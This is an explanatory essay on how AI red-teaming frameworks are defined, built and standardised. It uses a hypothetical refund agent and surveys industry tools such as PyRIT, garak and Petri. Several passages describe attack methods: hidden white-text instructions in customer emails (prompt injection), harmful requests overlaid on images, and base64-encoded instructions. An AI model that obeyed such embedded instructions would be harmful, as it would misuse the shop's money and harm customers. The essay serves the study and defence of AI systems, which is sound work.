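# Industry contributions to AI red-teaming frameworks: how shared testing standards are built and whether they improve safety assurance

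## What a red-teaming framework is and who takes part

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful or insecure behaviour in an AI system. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, or an automated assistant to hand over another customer's address. A red-teaming framework is a reusable written procedure for such tests. It specifies what the testers attack, who they are, what access they have, how success is judged and what the report includes. Companies that build or sell AI supply much of what these frameworks need, including definitions, software, test data, access to models, staff and money. The tests usually target these companies' own products, so it matters who writes the procedure and who can check the result.

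The term "red teaming" comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop game called Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

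Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but within a year red-teaming was government policy. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that people inside and outside the companies would test their models before release. In August the White House co-hosted a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of attendees signed up to attack eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes tasks such as getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence and making it reveal a fake credit card number. By the end of October an industry body and the US government had each published a definition of red-teaming.

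### Three definitions

The industry definition comes from *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. It defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's text. It also includes the work after teams find a fault, when they use their findings to decide what to measure and mitigate, then run the tests again. It does not specify who the testers should be or whether they must imitate any particular attacker.

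Six days later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Developers often take part, and the testing usually happens in a controlled setting. The definition's examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, but it does not mention repair. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that this wording is not limited to security and does not strictly require adversarial methods. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the first sentence of its definition remains in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

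Computer security has an older and narrower definition. NIST's *red team* entry defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The group aims to improve the defence by demonstrating what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders in an operational environment. This definition includes authorisation, an adversary to emulate and a defending side, which the two AI definitions lack or make optional. It does not cover harm that occurs without an attacker.

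Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, built on a large language model, that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval. If the agent turns down valid claims more often when the customer has a foreign-sounding name, that is a finding under the executive order's definition and probably under the Forum's, since a discriminatory refusal is a harmful output. A security red team using the older definition would have no reason to look for it. If a caller talks an employee into revealing the password to the refund system, the security team would report that, but a tester using the order's definition could reasonably say that the AI system had no flaw.

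Other sources define red teaming differently. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude any testing a company does with its own staff. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* (2023) observed that in AI the term had come to include any program that lets users try prompts and see what goes wrong. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues (2024), called red teaming as the executive order describes it "strikingly vague", partly because the order did not specify which undesirable behaviours count. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, and its planned scope begins with definitions.

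### Neighbouring methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For the refund agent, it might hold 500 stored emails, some honest and some fraudulent, each with the decision the shop's policy requires. Every version of the agent gets the same emails, so the shop can compare this month's score with last month's. A red-teamer instead writes each new email based on the agent's last reply. If the agent rejects a claim about a broken kettle, the tester forges a courier's report and tries again. Each method supplies material for the other. In the Frontier Model Forum brief, Microsoft describes how examples from its weekly sessions on Bing Chat, a search chatbot, became seeds for larger measurement datasets. Google DeepMind had one language model write attack questions for another and collected about 500,000 that drew offensive replies.

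Penetration testing is closer to red teaming, and the two are often confused. NIST's *penetration testing* entry gives several definitions, most of which describe assessors trying, under set constraints, to get past a system's security features. At the shop, they would look for a hole in the email server or a route into the refund database. But the agent can fail without a break-in, as when a customer sends an email through the usual channel with a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a system follows instructions contained in material it should treat as data. Security red teaming also goes beyond penetration testing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes it as covering the whole organisation, so testers may telephone staff or look over their shoulders,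 and the exercise also tests how well the organisation defends itself.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The shop's supplier might check whether the model behind the agent can forge a convincing courier's report or find a bug in payment software. A high score is not in itself a failure. A red team tests whether somebody can use that ability to cause harm despite the safeguards. Companies do not consistently distinguish the two terms. Anthropic's case study in the Forum's brief is called "frontier threats red teaming", but much of it is capability evaluation. Specialists defined diagnostic tasks that would reveal dangerous knowledge, then spent more than 150 hours probing a model for help with biological harm, through an interface without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety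 Evaluations* later acknowledged that evaluations of advanced models differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology.

An audit compares records and practices with a stated criterion. The shop's auditor would check whether a person approved every refund above $200, whether the logs are complete and whether the shop closed last year's findings on time. The auditor might never send a hostile email but could use a red-team report as evidence.

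### The parts of a framework

A usable framework has eight parts. The table fills in each one for the refund agent, with illustrative figures.

| Part | What it fixes | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers, goals, resources and access the test assumes | A customer with a genuine account and no inside help, who wants money the shop does not owe and has a week to get it |
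| Scope | What testers may attack | The agent, its email intake, the order database and the refund tool, all in a copy of the live system; the bank's systems and real customers are off limits |
| Access | What testers can see and use | A customer account and the log of the agent's actions, but not its written instructions |
| Attack procedure | How testers work and when they stop | Two people and one attack program; up to 50 emails for each goal, each adjusted to the last reply |
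| Success criterion | What counts as a successful attack | The test ledger shows a refund that the written policy forbids; a promise of a refund does not count |
| Severity scale | How bad a success is | Low: a wrong statement of policy. Medium: one improper refund. High: a trick that anyone could copy. Critical: access to other customers' data |
| Reporting | What goes to whom, and when | Transcripts, software versions and all attempts, failures included; critical findings reach the shop within a day, and the model's developer if the fault lies in the model |
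| Repair and retest | Who fixes the fault and how anyone knows | A named engineer has 14 days; testers repeat the attack with variations and check that honest customers still get refunds |

Microsoft's findings depended largely on what its testers examined and what access they had. More than 20 of its specialists first probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's own safeguards. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat with safeguards included. The second group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the model and the product, because many risks depend on the application. Testing the model alone could not show, for example, whether the shop's refund tool checks the order number.

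The success criterion needs a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Whether a text is offensive is much more open to dispute than whether a ledger entry exists, and DeepMind's figure of 500,000 depends on the verdicts of an automated scoring model. The report should include failed attempts because they are needed to calculate the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts.

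NIST has all parties agree on rules of engagement before a penetration test starts, and the upper rows of the table serve the same purpose for tests of an AI system. The last row gets less public attention. Majumdar and colleagues say it should cover tracking each issue, ranking it by risk, mitigating it and verifying that the fix has not caused new problems. They argue that red teaming without these steps is only for show.

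### The model and the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is too narrow in scope. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a designated group challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone committed to it, whereas AI companies mostly test something they have already built and concentrate on the model. They propose micro-level red teaming, which attacks the model, and macro-level red teaming, which follows the whole system through seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement). They add a "meta-level" for risks that arise when components, people and organisations interact, with recommendations that include shared channels for reporting flaws and continuous monitoring for changes in behaviour.

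For the refund agent, micro-level red-teaming would mean testing it with the hostile email. At the inception stage, a macro-level team would ask whether refunds need a language model at all. At the design stage, it would ask why the component that reads strangers' messages also spends money. At later stages, it would examine how the agent behaves when the order database fails, how it performs after the refund policy changes, and what happens to stored customer emails once the shop switches it off.

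The case for this rests on history and other people's research. The authors ran no experiment comparing the faults found by broad and narrow exercises. They also concede that security methods may not transfer to systems with probabilistic behaviour, and that tools for tracing a fault across components do not yet exist. The critique is too harsh as a description of what companies say they do. The Forum's definition already covers the full system, and CSET noted in 2023 that Google's published account of its red teaming included model theft and hidden triggers planted in a model, while NVIDIA's covered the entire development pipeline. The critique is a better fit for red teaming's public image, since CSET also observed that the DEF CON competition and the publicity around GPT-4 had tied the term to prompting.

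Breadth also has a drawback, because a team that reviews the business case, the data policy and the retirement plan will struggle to write a success criterion for any of them or to say when it has finished. I think the design question is the most valuable part of the proposal for the shop, since a separate program that checks every refund against the order record would stop whole types of attack, including ones that no tester has thought of.

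### From found flaws to safety assurance

Safety assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the red team reports eleven ways to get an improper refund and the shop repairs them all. The report proves that those eleven faults existed, but how many remain depends on how much of the system the testers covered, and there is no agreed way to measure that. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, says the practice aims for a view of a system's entire "harm surface" but concedes that it lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. In the Frontier Model Forum brief, Anthropic calls the process "more art than science", DeepMind warns that manual results vary with the tester's creativity, and OpenAI states that its work on GPT-4 was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible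 risks.

Even if every attack in a test fails, later attacks may succeed. Suppose testers drew 300 attack emails at random from everything that fraudsters might send, and all 300 failed. The true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate there is a roughly 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) that all 300 would fail. A fraudster who sent 1,000 such emails could then expect about ten refunds. In practice, testers cannot sample at random from future attacks, because attackers change their methods when they see what fails.

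Some faults also stay hidden for reasons unrelated to the testers' skill. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are often unpredictable and hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI red teaming should be part of the process of testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades.

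For the refund agent, assurance would start from a claim, such as that improper refunds will stay below $5,000 a month. The shop could support this claim with a spending cap in ordinary code outside the model, test records for that cap, daily monitoring and a rule that every update triggers a retest. Red-teamers would then look for flaws in the argument as well as in the agent. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar job, which is to find the ways a system does not work as intended and then find fixes.

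### Who does the testing, and who counts as industry

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, the tester is a customer or works under the developer's direction. In third-party testing, the tester is independent of both the developer and the customer. If the shop built the refund agent, its own engineers are the first party. A security firm the shop hires is a second party, and so is a retail chain that tries the agent before buying a copy. A consumer organisation or government institute that chooses its own tests and answers to neither side is a third party.

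The label describes the tester's relationship to the developer, so one company can change category within a single project. Microsoft's specialists were second-party testers when they probed GPT-4, because they were examining OpenAI's model as a prospective customer, but first-party testers when they attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's own product. The 41 outside researchers and professionals whom OpenAI recruited for GPT-4 were also second-party testers, because OpenAI chose both the risk areas and the people. None of this work would be red teaming under Spring and Bawa's definition.

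Industry here means four kinds of business. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the systems. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers and often the models. Security vendors sell testing and protective software. HiddenLayer's *Three Distinct Categories of AI Red Teaming* gives the example of the company's work on a model used by a financial-services client. Paid evaluators supply testers under contract. The categories overlap, and Microsoft and Google belong to both of the first two. Both were founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

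People in these businesses understand the job differently. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that staff at outsourcing firms saw red teaming as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management specialist compared it to content moderation done in advance. The study found that industry teams worked under tighter operational constraints than academic teams, which tended to be more systematic. Recruitment also varies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by whether they used expert red-teamers, subject specialists or crowdworkers, and by size, from fewer than 100 participants to 1,000 or more. The shop could choose people who know how language models fail, people who know how refund fraud works, or a crowd that resembles its customers.

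## What companies contribute and what each contribution decides

The shop with the refund agent is unlikely to write all eight parts of its framework from scratch. It would probably copy a list of harms from the company that supplies its language model, download a testing tool from Microsoft or NVIDIA, take attack prompts from a public dataset and hire a firm to run the test. Each borrowed part includes a decision. The list of harms determines what can count as a failure, and the tool's scoring rule affects how many failures are reported. The shop can change many of these decisions if somebody notices them.

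### Harm categories and usage policies

A tester can report a violation only if some rule defines one. In *garak*, the paper that introduced NVIDIA's open-source testing tool of that name, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue that where a model has no policy, "there is no failure mode". In their view, coaxing hostile text out of such a model may be bad form but is not a security issue.

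OpenAI sets its own rules for judging what outside testers find. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), after testers submit their transcripts, staff work out which examples an existing policy covers and whether they break it. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. The paper acknowledges that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but the company makes the decision.

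OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o shows how much discretion a company has in turning a red-teaming finding into a test. Testers noticed that the model, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI could have treated this as a fraud risk or as a product defect, and its paper mentions both. It then built an automated test that detects whether the output departs from the assistant's preset voice. A test designed around fraud might have measured whether a listener would mistake the imitation for the user.

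*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement at Microsoft, where the red team and the Office of Responsible AI define categories of harmful content together, following an internal standard. NVIDIA has published its red team's framework, which lists as its first goal addressing the risks that the organisation "cares about and wants to eliminate". It groups these as technical, reputational and compliance risks. Reputational risk covers model behaviour that reflects poorly on the organisation, and NVIDIA extends it to releasing a model with a broad effect on society. NVIDIA's testing method has a separate phase for harm and abuse, but a shop that copied the three risk categories would probably classify wrongly refusing a customer as a reputational risk, even though the customer loses money whether or not anyone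 hears about it.

Categories also affect the summary of the results. garak can group one set of results under several published lists of risks, including the top ten for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. Derczynski and colleagues note that different groupings produce different top-level results. A manager who reads only the first page of the report could therefore get a different idea of the agent's main weakness depending on which list the tester selected.

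### Published methods

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack by five elements: the system, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness these exploit, and the impact. For the refund agent, the actor might be a fraudster, the technique a hidden instruction in an email, the weakness the agent's inability to tell instructions from data, and the impact a lost $200. The actor may also be an honest customer who triggers a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse in that case. A shop that adopts their scheme will therefore also test for harm without an attacker, which the older security definition of a red team leaves out.

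"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" recommends choosing the impact first and working backwards to the ways of causing it. It also concludes that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses across a whole system. In one of its five case studies, a model often complied with harmful requests overlaid as text on an image, though it usually refused them in writing. In another, an outdated video component could have exposed internal resources, and the remedy was a routine update and isolation from the network. In a third, which involved no attacker, testers sent an image generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times each, and recorded by hand which gender it depicted.

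These are a company's accounts of its own work, and the paper does not compare success rates for simple and optimised attacks, so its claim about simple methods rests on practitioners' testimony. A study the paper cites is consistent with that claim. It found that web pages that had evaded a phishing detector relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching logos.

OpenAI's paper is mostly about organising people. Organisers first choose the testers and threat models, then decide on the model version, instructions and interface, and finally sort the data and build evaluations from it. Internal teams set the first priorities because they have seen early results and know what abilities to expect, and outsiders then narrow or widen the list. Testers usually record each finding in a set format, with the exchange, its category and a level of risk, which makes the finding easier to turn into an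 automated test. The format may also favour faults that fit into one prompt and one reply, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that documentation will have to change for long conversations and for models that call other systems.

NVIDIA's framework mainly provides a way to classify findings. It places each one by phase in the life of a machine-learning system, with eight phases from the first idea to retirement, and by four kinds of assessment work: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. NVIDIA states that the method organises processes and does not prescribe them, so a company that adopts it must still decide what to attack first and how serious a result is.

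None of these methods sets a pass mark. Microsoft's paper lists standardisation among its open questions and invites other teams to use parts of its scheme. The clearest changes in practice in 2025 and 2026 were to Microsoft's software. The company revised how its main tool evaluates attacks and packaged the tool so that people could run it with little preparation.

### How PyRIT turns a goal into a result

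That tool is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source package that Microsoft's red team developed for its own operations. Microsoft describes it as a set of interchangeable parts. A test of the refund agent could run like this:

1. The tester writes an objective, such as obtaining a refund that the shop's policy forbids.
2. An attack module supplies a message, either from a stored dataset or from a second language model that acts as the attacker.
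3. Converters may change the message, for example by rephrasing it or putting it into a Word document.
4. PyRIT sends the message to the target, which here is the email intake of the test copy.
5. A scorer, PyRIT's term for the judge, evaluates the reply. In an attack with several turns, a verdict of "false" leads to another message, up to a set limit, and a verdict of "true" ends the attack.
6. A database stores the conversation and the verdict.

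The scorer defines success for the rest of this loop because it supplies the final count and determines when the attacker stops. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft's scorers changed. The first ones matched strings, so a reply containing "Sorry" could count as a refusal. Microsoft then used language models to judge replies, but they sometimes mistook off-topic answers for harmful ones and could miss harmful content behind disclaimers or polite wording. By April 2026, people had graded several hundred replies, which let the team compare each scorer's verdicts with human ones.

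Two definitions of success compete in those measurements. One scorer counts an attack as successful if the target did not refuse. Another has a language model judge whether the reply met the objective. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* lists the accuracy of both, along with their precision (the share of counted successes that people confirmed) and recall (the share of people's successes that the scorer found). The figures imply a set of 395 replies, of which people judged 191 to be successes. The number a scorer counts equals 191 multiplied by its recall and divided by its precision:

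- did not refuse: 191 × 0.958 ÷ 0.759 ≈ 241 successes, or 61 per cent
- objective met: 191 × 0.702 ÷ 0.887 ≈ 151 successes, or 38 per cent

The human figure is 48 per cent. The same replies would therefore look far more or less alarming depending on which scorer a tester picked. Microsoft ranks the scorers by F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, and PyRIT tags the best one so that users can select it. The top-ranked scorer in the published ranking counts every reply that is not a refusal.

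That would be a poor choice for the shop. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* counts an answer on an unrelated subject as a refusal, but not a clarifying question. If the agent asked a fraudster for an order number, the scorer would record a success and end the attack before any money moved.

PyRIT's general true/false scorer comes closer to the shop's criterion. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, it judges whether the attack met the objective unless the tester supplies a more specific question. But it normally judges the text of a reply, so it might accept "your refund is on its way" even if the payment system had rejected the request. To apply its own criterion, the shop would have to write a scorer that checks the test ledger. PyRIT allows this, and Microsoft's *Scanner Configuration Reference* shows that the success question is in a separate file that users can replace.

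Nobody has published how many users make such changes. Microsoft intends PyRIT's ready-made scenarios to "take almost no effort to run with default values". Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0 to July 2026 and reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September, though download counts usually include automated reinstallations. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* explains that a scenario also sends each request without any attack technique, unless the user turns this off. This default is useful because it would show the shop whether its agent fails even when nobody tries to trick it.

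### garak, Petri and Inspect

garak resembles the scanners that security staff run over a computer network. Its generators connect it to a target, its probes send up to thousands of prompts in a run, and its detectors check the replies. Optional "buffs" vary the wording or encoding of the prompts. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness. Some detectors search for a phrase that a known jailbreak (an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse) causes a model to print, so for those probes success means that the phrase appeared. Others are classifiers trained to recognise, for instance, toxic text.

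Derczynski and colleagues say that treating garak's results as a benchmark is pointless because users can configure each run differently. The results also don't cover faults in the surrounding system, such as weak access controls.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automates a different kind of test, in which the target model may misbehave without being attacked. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the target's user and simulates the tools the target can call, and another model grades the transcript for behaviours such as deception or flattery. If testers run Petri unchanged, Anthropic's list of behaviours has the same role as the success question in PyRIT.

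Petri runs on Inspect, a general evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Users choose the task and scorer, but Inspect has defaults. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, wrong answers and missing answers, including detected refusals, score zero and stay in the denominator. In a capability evaluation, a model that refuses to forge a courier's report therefore gets the same score as one that cannot forge it, although in a red-team exercise the refusal would be a success for the defence.

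Tools also differ in how they score partial compliance. According to *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, the default breach threshold equals the score for partial engagement, so an agent that only partly complies counts as breached. The attack success rate excludes attacks that end in a crash.

Further choices determine which results carry over from one program to another. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security flaws, can import results from PyRIT, but it leaves out attacks that the target refused. It also keeps numerical scores out of its severity ratings, on the grounds that testers configure scorers for each campaign and the scales "are not comparable between runs". A team that kept only the imported findings could not calculate an attack success rate, which requires a count of failed attempts.

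### Attack data and labels

Whoever supplies attack data decides which attacks a test repeats. garak includes a probe in which one language model attacks another and adapts to its replies. Its makers trained the attacking model on Anthropic's published conversations between human red-teamers and a chatbot, using the turns that had led to toxic replies. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers have used the same conversations to train models against such failures, so a target may already have learned from the attacks it faces. A good score would then be weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. garak can store its successful attacks on the user's machine and retrain the attacking model on them, which reduces the problem for people who run it often.

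OpenAI has used testers' prompts to generate larger test sets. Red-teamers found gaps in how DALL-E 3, an image generator, handled areas such as misleading pictures and sexually explicit content. GPT-4 then wrote more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each one. OpenAI can repeat such a test cheaply whenever the system changes. But GPT-4 is OpenAI's own model, and it both wrote many of the prompts and judged the responses, so a blind spot in it could affect both steps.

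Human labels also reflect a company's choices. Song writes that members of Microsoft's red team and expert vendors used PyRIT's own rubrics to grade the replies used to check its scorers. The labelled set for true/false scorers covers eight categories, including privacy, self-harm and violence, but none is specific to refund fraud. A scorer that agrees with people about violent text may do worse on forged receipts, and the shop would need its own labelled examples to find out.

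The law limits the data that testers can collect on child sexual abuse material. Creating such images is a crime in many countries, even for testing, so a team cannot prompt an image model repeatedly and count the failures. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse, has issued guidance on red teaming within these limits. A framework therefore cannot use "the model produced the material" as its success criterion. Testers have to judge an earlier point, such as whether the system blocks the request before generating anything. This indirect evidence leaves more doubt about what the model could do if the block failed.

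### Model access

A developer also decides which version of a model testers may use, and Ahmad and colleagues compare the options. Testing a model without safeguards helps reveal its underlying risks, but that version is harder to use and differs from what customers will get. If the model has some safeguards, testers can examine its refusals. A version with safeguards on both the model and the system may still lack account monitoring and enforcement. Only the released product has all of these protections, but the public is already using it at that stage.

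The shop will usually have access only to the released product. If the agent rejects a fraudulent email, the shop may be unable to tell whether the model refused or the supplier's filter blocked the message. PyRIT's refusal scorer counts a fully blocked response as a refusal. That is good enough for a shop that wants to know whether fraudsters get paid, but a shop that plans to move the agent to a supplier with weaker filters needs to know whether the model itself refused.

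Limited access to a model can rule out some testing methods and leave other tests incomplete. Some optimised attacks use a model's internal calculations, which most commercial systems do not expose, so a framework designed for outside users has to omit them. When garak's makers used their attacking model on a system from Cohere, another developer, the company's interface rejected the toxic prompts, so they could not obtain full results.

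### Threat information

Companies that run popular models see many attacks before anyone else does. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in advanced models. This lets one company test for attacks that another has seen. However, the members decide what to share, and the shop is not a member. Ahmad and colleagues explain such restrictions by noting that revealing a jailbreak before it is widely known can help people misuse a model.

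Some information is shared openly. Microsoft maps its techniques, where possible, to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, and garak users can upload findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, an open archive. A team that built its threat model from these two sources would cover only the attacks that people chose to publish.

### Staff and money

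Budgets determine which tests take place. Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to carry out OpenAI's kind of external red teaming at scale. Even rich companies must set priorities. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 it looked more for experience with misinformation and bias in images. These choices affect what testers recognise as well as what they try, since a chemist may notice a dangerous detail that a lawyer would miss.

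Microsoft's red team turned to automation because testing every product by hand had become impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues still brought in specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where language models are less reliable judges. They tested the Phi-3.5 family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. It is still unclear how far this holds for languages with less training data, and finding out would require paying people who speak them.

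### Should developers shape the tests?

Developers supply so much of this material that they already largely shape the tests. The argument for this is that developers know their systems best, which leads to better tests, and that they have good reason to use that knowledge because a serious failure would hurt them too.

Developers' advantage in knowledge is greatest before release, when few others have seen the model. This knowledge can save them from running unnecessary tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so there is little point in testing whether it obeys instructions encoded that way. But developers do not know everything their models can do. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as base64, and OpenAI invested in further evaluations only afterwards.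 If OpenAI had excluded such tests based on what it expected, the ability might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Whether knowledge of a model leads to better tests depends on where people use the model. Microsoft's paper compares a model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records, where an error could do much more damage. A hospital knows things about that risk that the developer does not. Similarly, the supplier of the refund agent's model probably knows neither the refund policy nor how the shop's customers cheat. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to give them a large part in testing the model, but a weaker reason to let them define failure in every product built on it.

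Critics object that developers will define harms they already handle well, and this claim about motives is the hardest to support. It can happen without bad faith. A company that writes a policy, trains its model to follow it and then tests against the same policy will probably find fewer failures than a tester who starts from customers' complaints. *garak* warns of a similar effect from reused training data. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* observes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. This makes the objection difficult to settle, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether a missing category means that the model passed or that nobody tested it.

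Companies publish some unflattering results, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation and the error figures for PyRIT's scorers. This is some evidence that they don't look only where they expect to do well, but it doesn't show what they leave out. Finding that out would require comparing a company's harm categories with the harms that users later reported, and neither Microsoft's paper nor OpenAI's does this.

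Defenders of industry tools can answer that anyone may inspect and change open code and data. This is a strong reply for software. The licences of PyRIT and garak permit modification, and PyRIT 1.0 adopted some techniques from garak. Microsoft itself replaced PyRIT's scoring in the red-team agent of its Azure cloud service, which combines PyRIT's attack scenarios with scoring specific to Azure, according to release notes in NewReleases' *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.15.1* (2026). A critic who thinks a tool neglects discrimination in refunds can add prompts, labelled examples and a scorer for it.

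Changing a scorer takes work and makes results harder to compare. If a user changes the scorer's question, model or temperature setting, PyRIT treats it as a new scorer with no stored measurements, so the user would have to check it against human verdicts again. Microsoft's red team invites proposals for the official registry of measurements but decides what enters it.

The reply does not address what companies keep to themselves. The shop cannot read its supplier's private threat reports, demand a version of the model without safeguards or overrule the supplier's view that a model's response broke no policy. OpenAI's paper partly supports this criticism, concluding that red teaming needs externally set thresholds and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

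## How a shared testing standard is written and adopted

OpenAI's paper calls for thresholds set by someone outside the company. Four kinds of organisation now produce shared texts on testing AI: consortia of AI companies, consortia that anyone can join, formal standards bodies, and government institutes. They differ in who drafts the text, who has to agree to it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

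| Route | Who drafts | Who decides | Who pays | What the public sees | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company consortium (Frontier Model Forum) | Forum staff, from discussions among member firms | Member firms | Member firms | The finished report | None, beyond what each firm has promised |
| Open consortium (MLCommons, OWASP, MITRE ATLAS) | Volunteers and company staff; at MITRE, its own staff with outside contributions | Working groups, by consensus; at MITRE, its staff | Members and sponsors; at MITRE, largely the US government | Free texts, with some test material hidden | None, unless a buyer or contract requires it |
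| Formal standards (ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | National bodies, by vote | Experts' employers, national bodies and buyers of the text | The finished text, usually for sale | Voluntary, but European law can reward compliance |
| Government institute (NIST, CAISI, UK AISI) | Officials, with advice from companies | The agencies | Taxpayers, with some company help | Anything from the full text to nothing | Mostly voluntary |

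### Company policies become common text

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a frontier AI framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger further tests or safeguards. The policies describe similar concerns in different words. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records where experts from the member firms agreed when they discussed the firms' thresholds for cyberattacks.

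The six companies' thresholds, as of January 2026, vary a good deal. Amazon asks whether a model gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" in finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Meta describes outcomes, such as an automated end-to-end break-in at a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication. Microsoft has four risk levels and OpenAI has two. The Forum derives two common thresholds from these. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a complete attack without human help.

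The companies agree more on these words than on how to measure them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no fixed meaning, so each developer must still judge how much help is too much. It also found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, although several thresholds depend on whether a model can attack a well-protected target. The Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that members cite, though it describes the list as incomplete. Seven are cited by only one company, and none by more than three. Two companies could therefore test the same model with different benchmarks, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the common text.

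A consortium that keeps only what its members' policies have in common leaves some content out. The Forum notes that the policies generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be capable of the most harm. Microsoft's highest level covers help for such attackers, but neither common threshold does. A company that copied only the shared version would miss that part of Microsoft's policy.

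The report is more useful on methods. It describes capture-the-flag exercises (isolated hacking puzzles), simulated networks, benchmarks, expert red-teaming, and controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI help. It also acknowledges that capture-the-flag results are hard to compare because developers give models different tools, and that simulated networks may be unrealistic because nobody is defending them. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination would establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. People who had never run these tests would probably have missed some of these problems.

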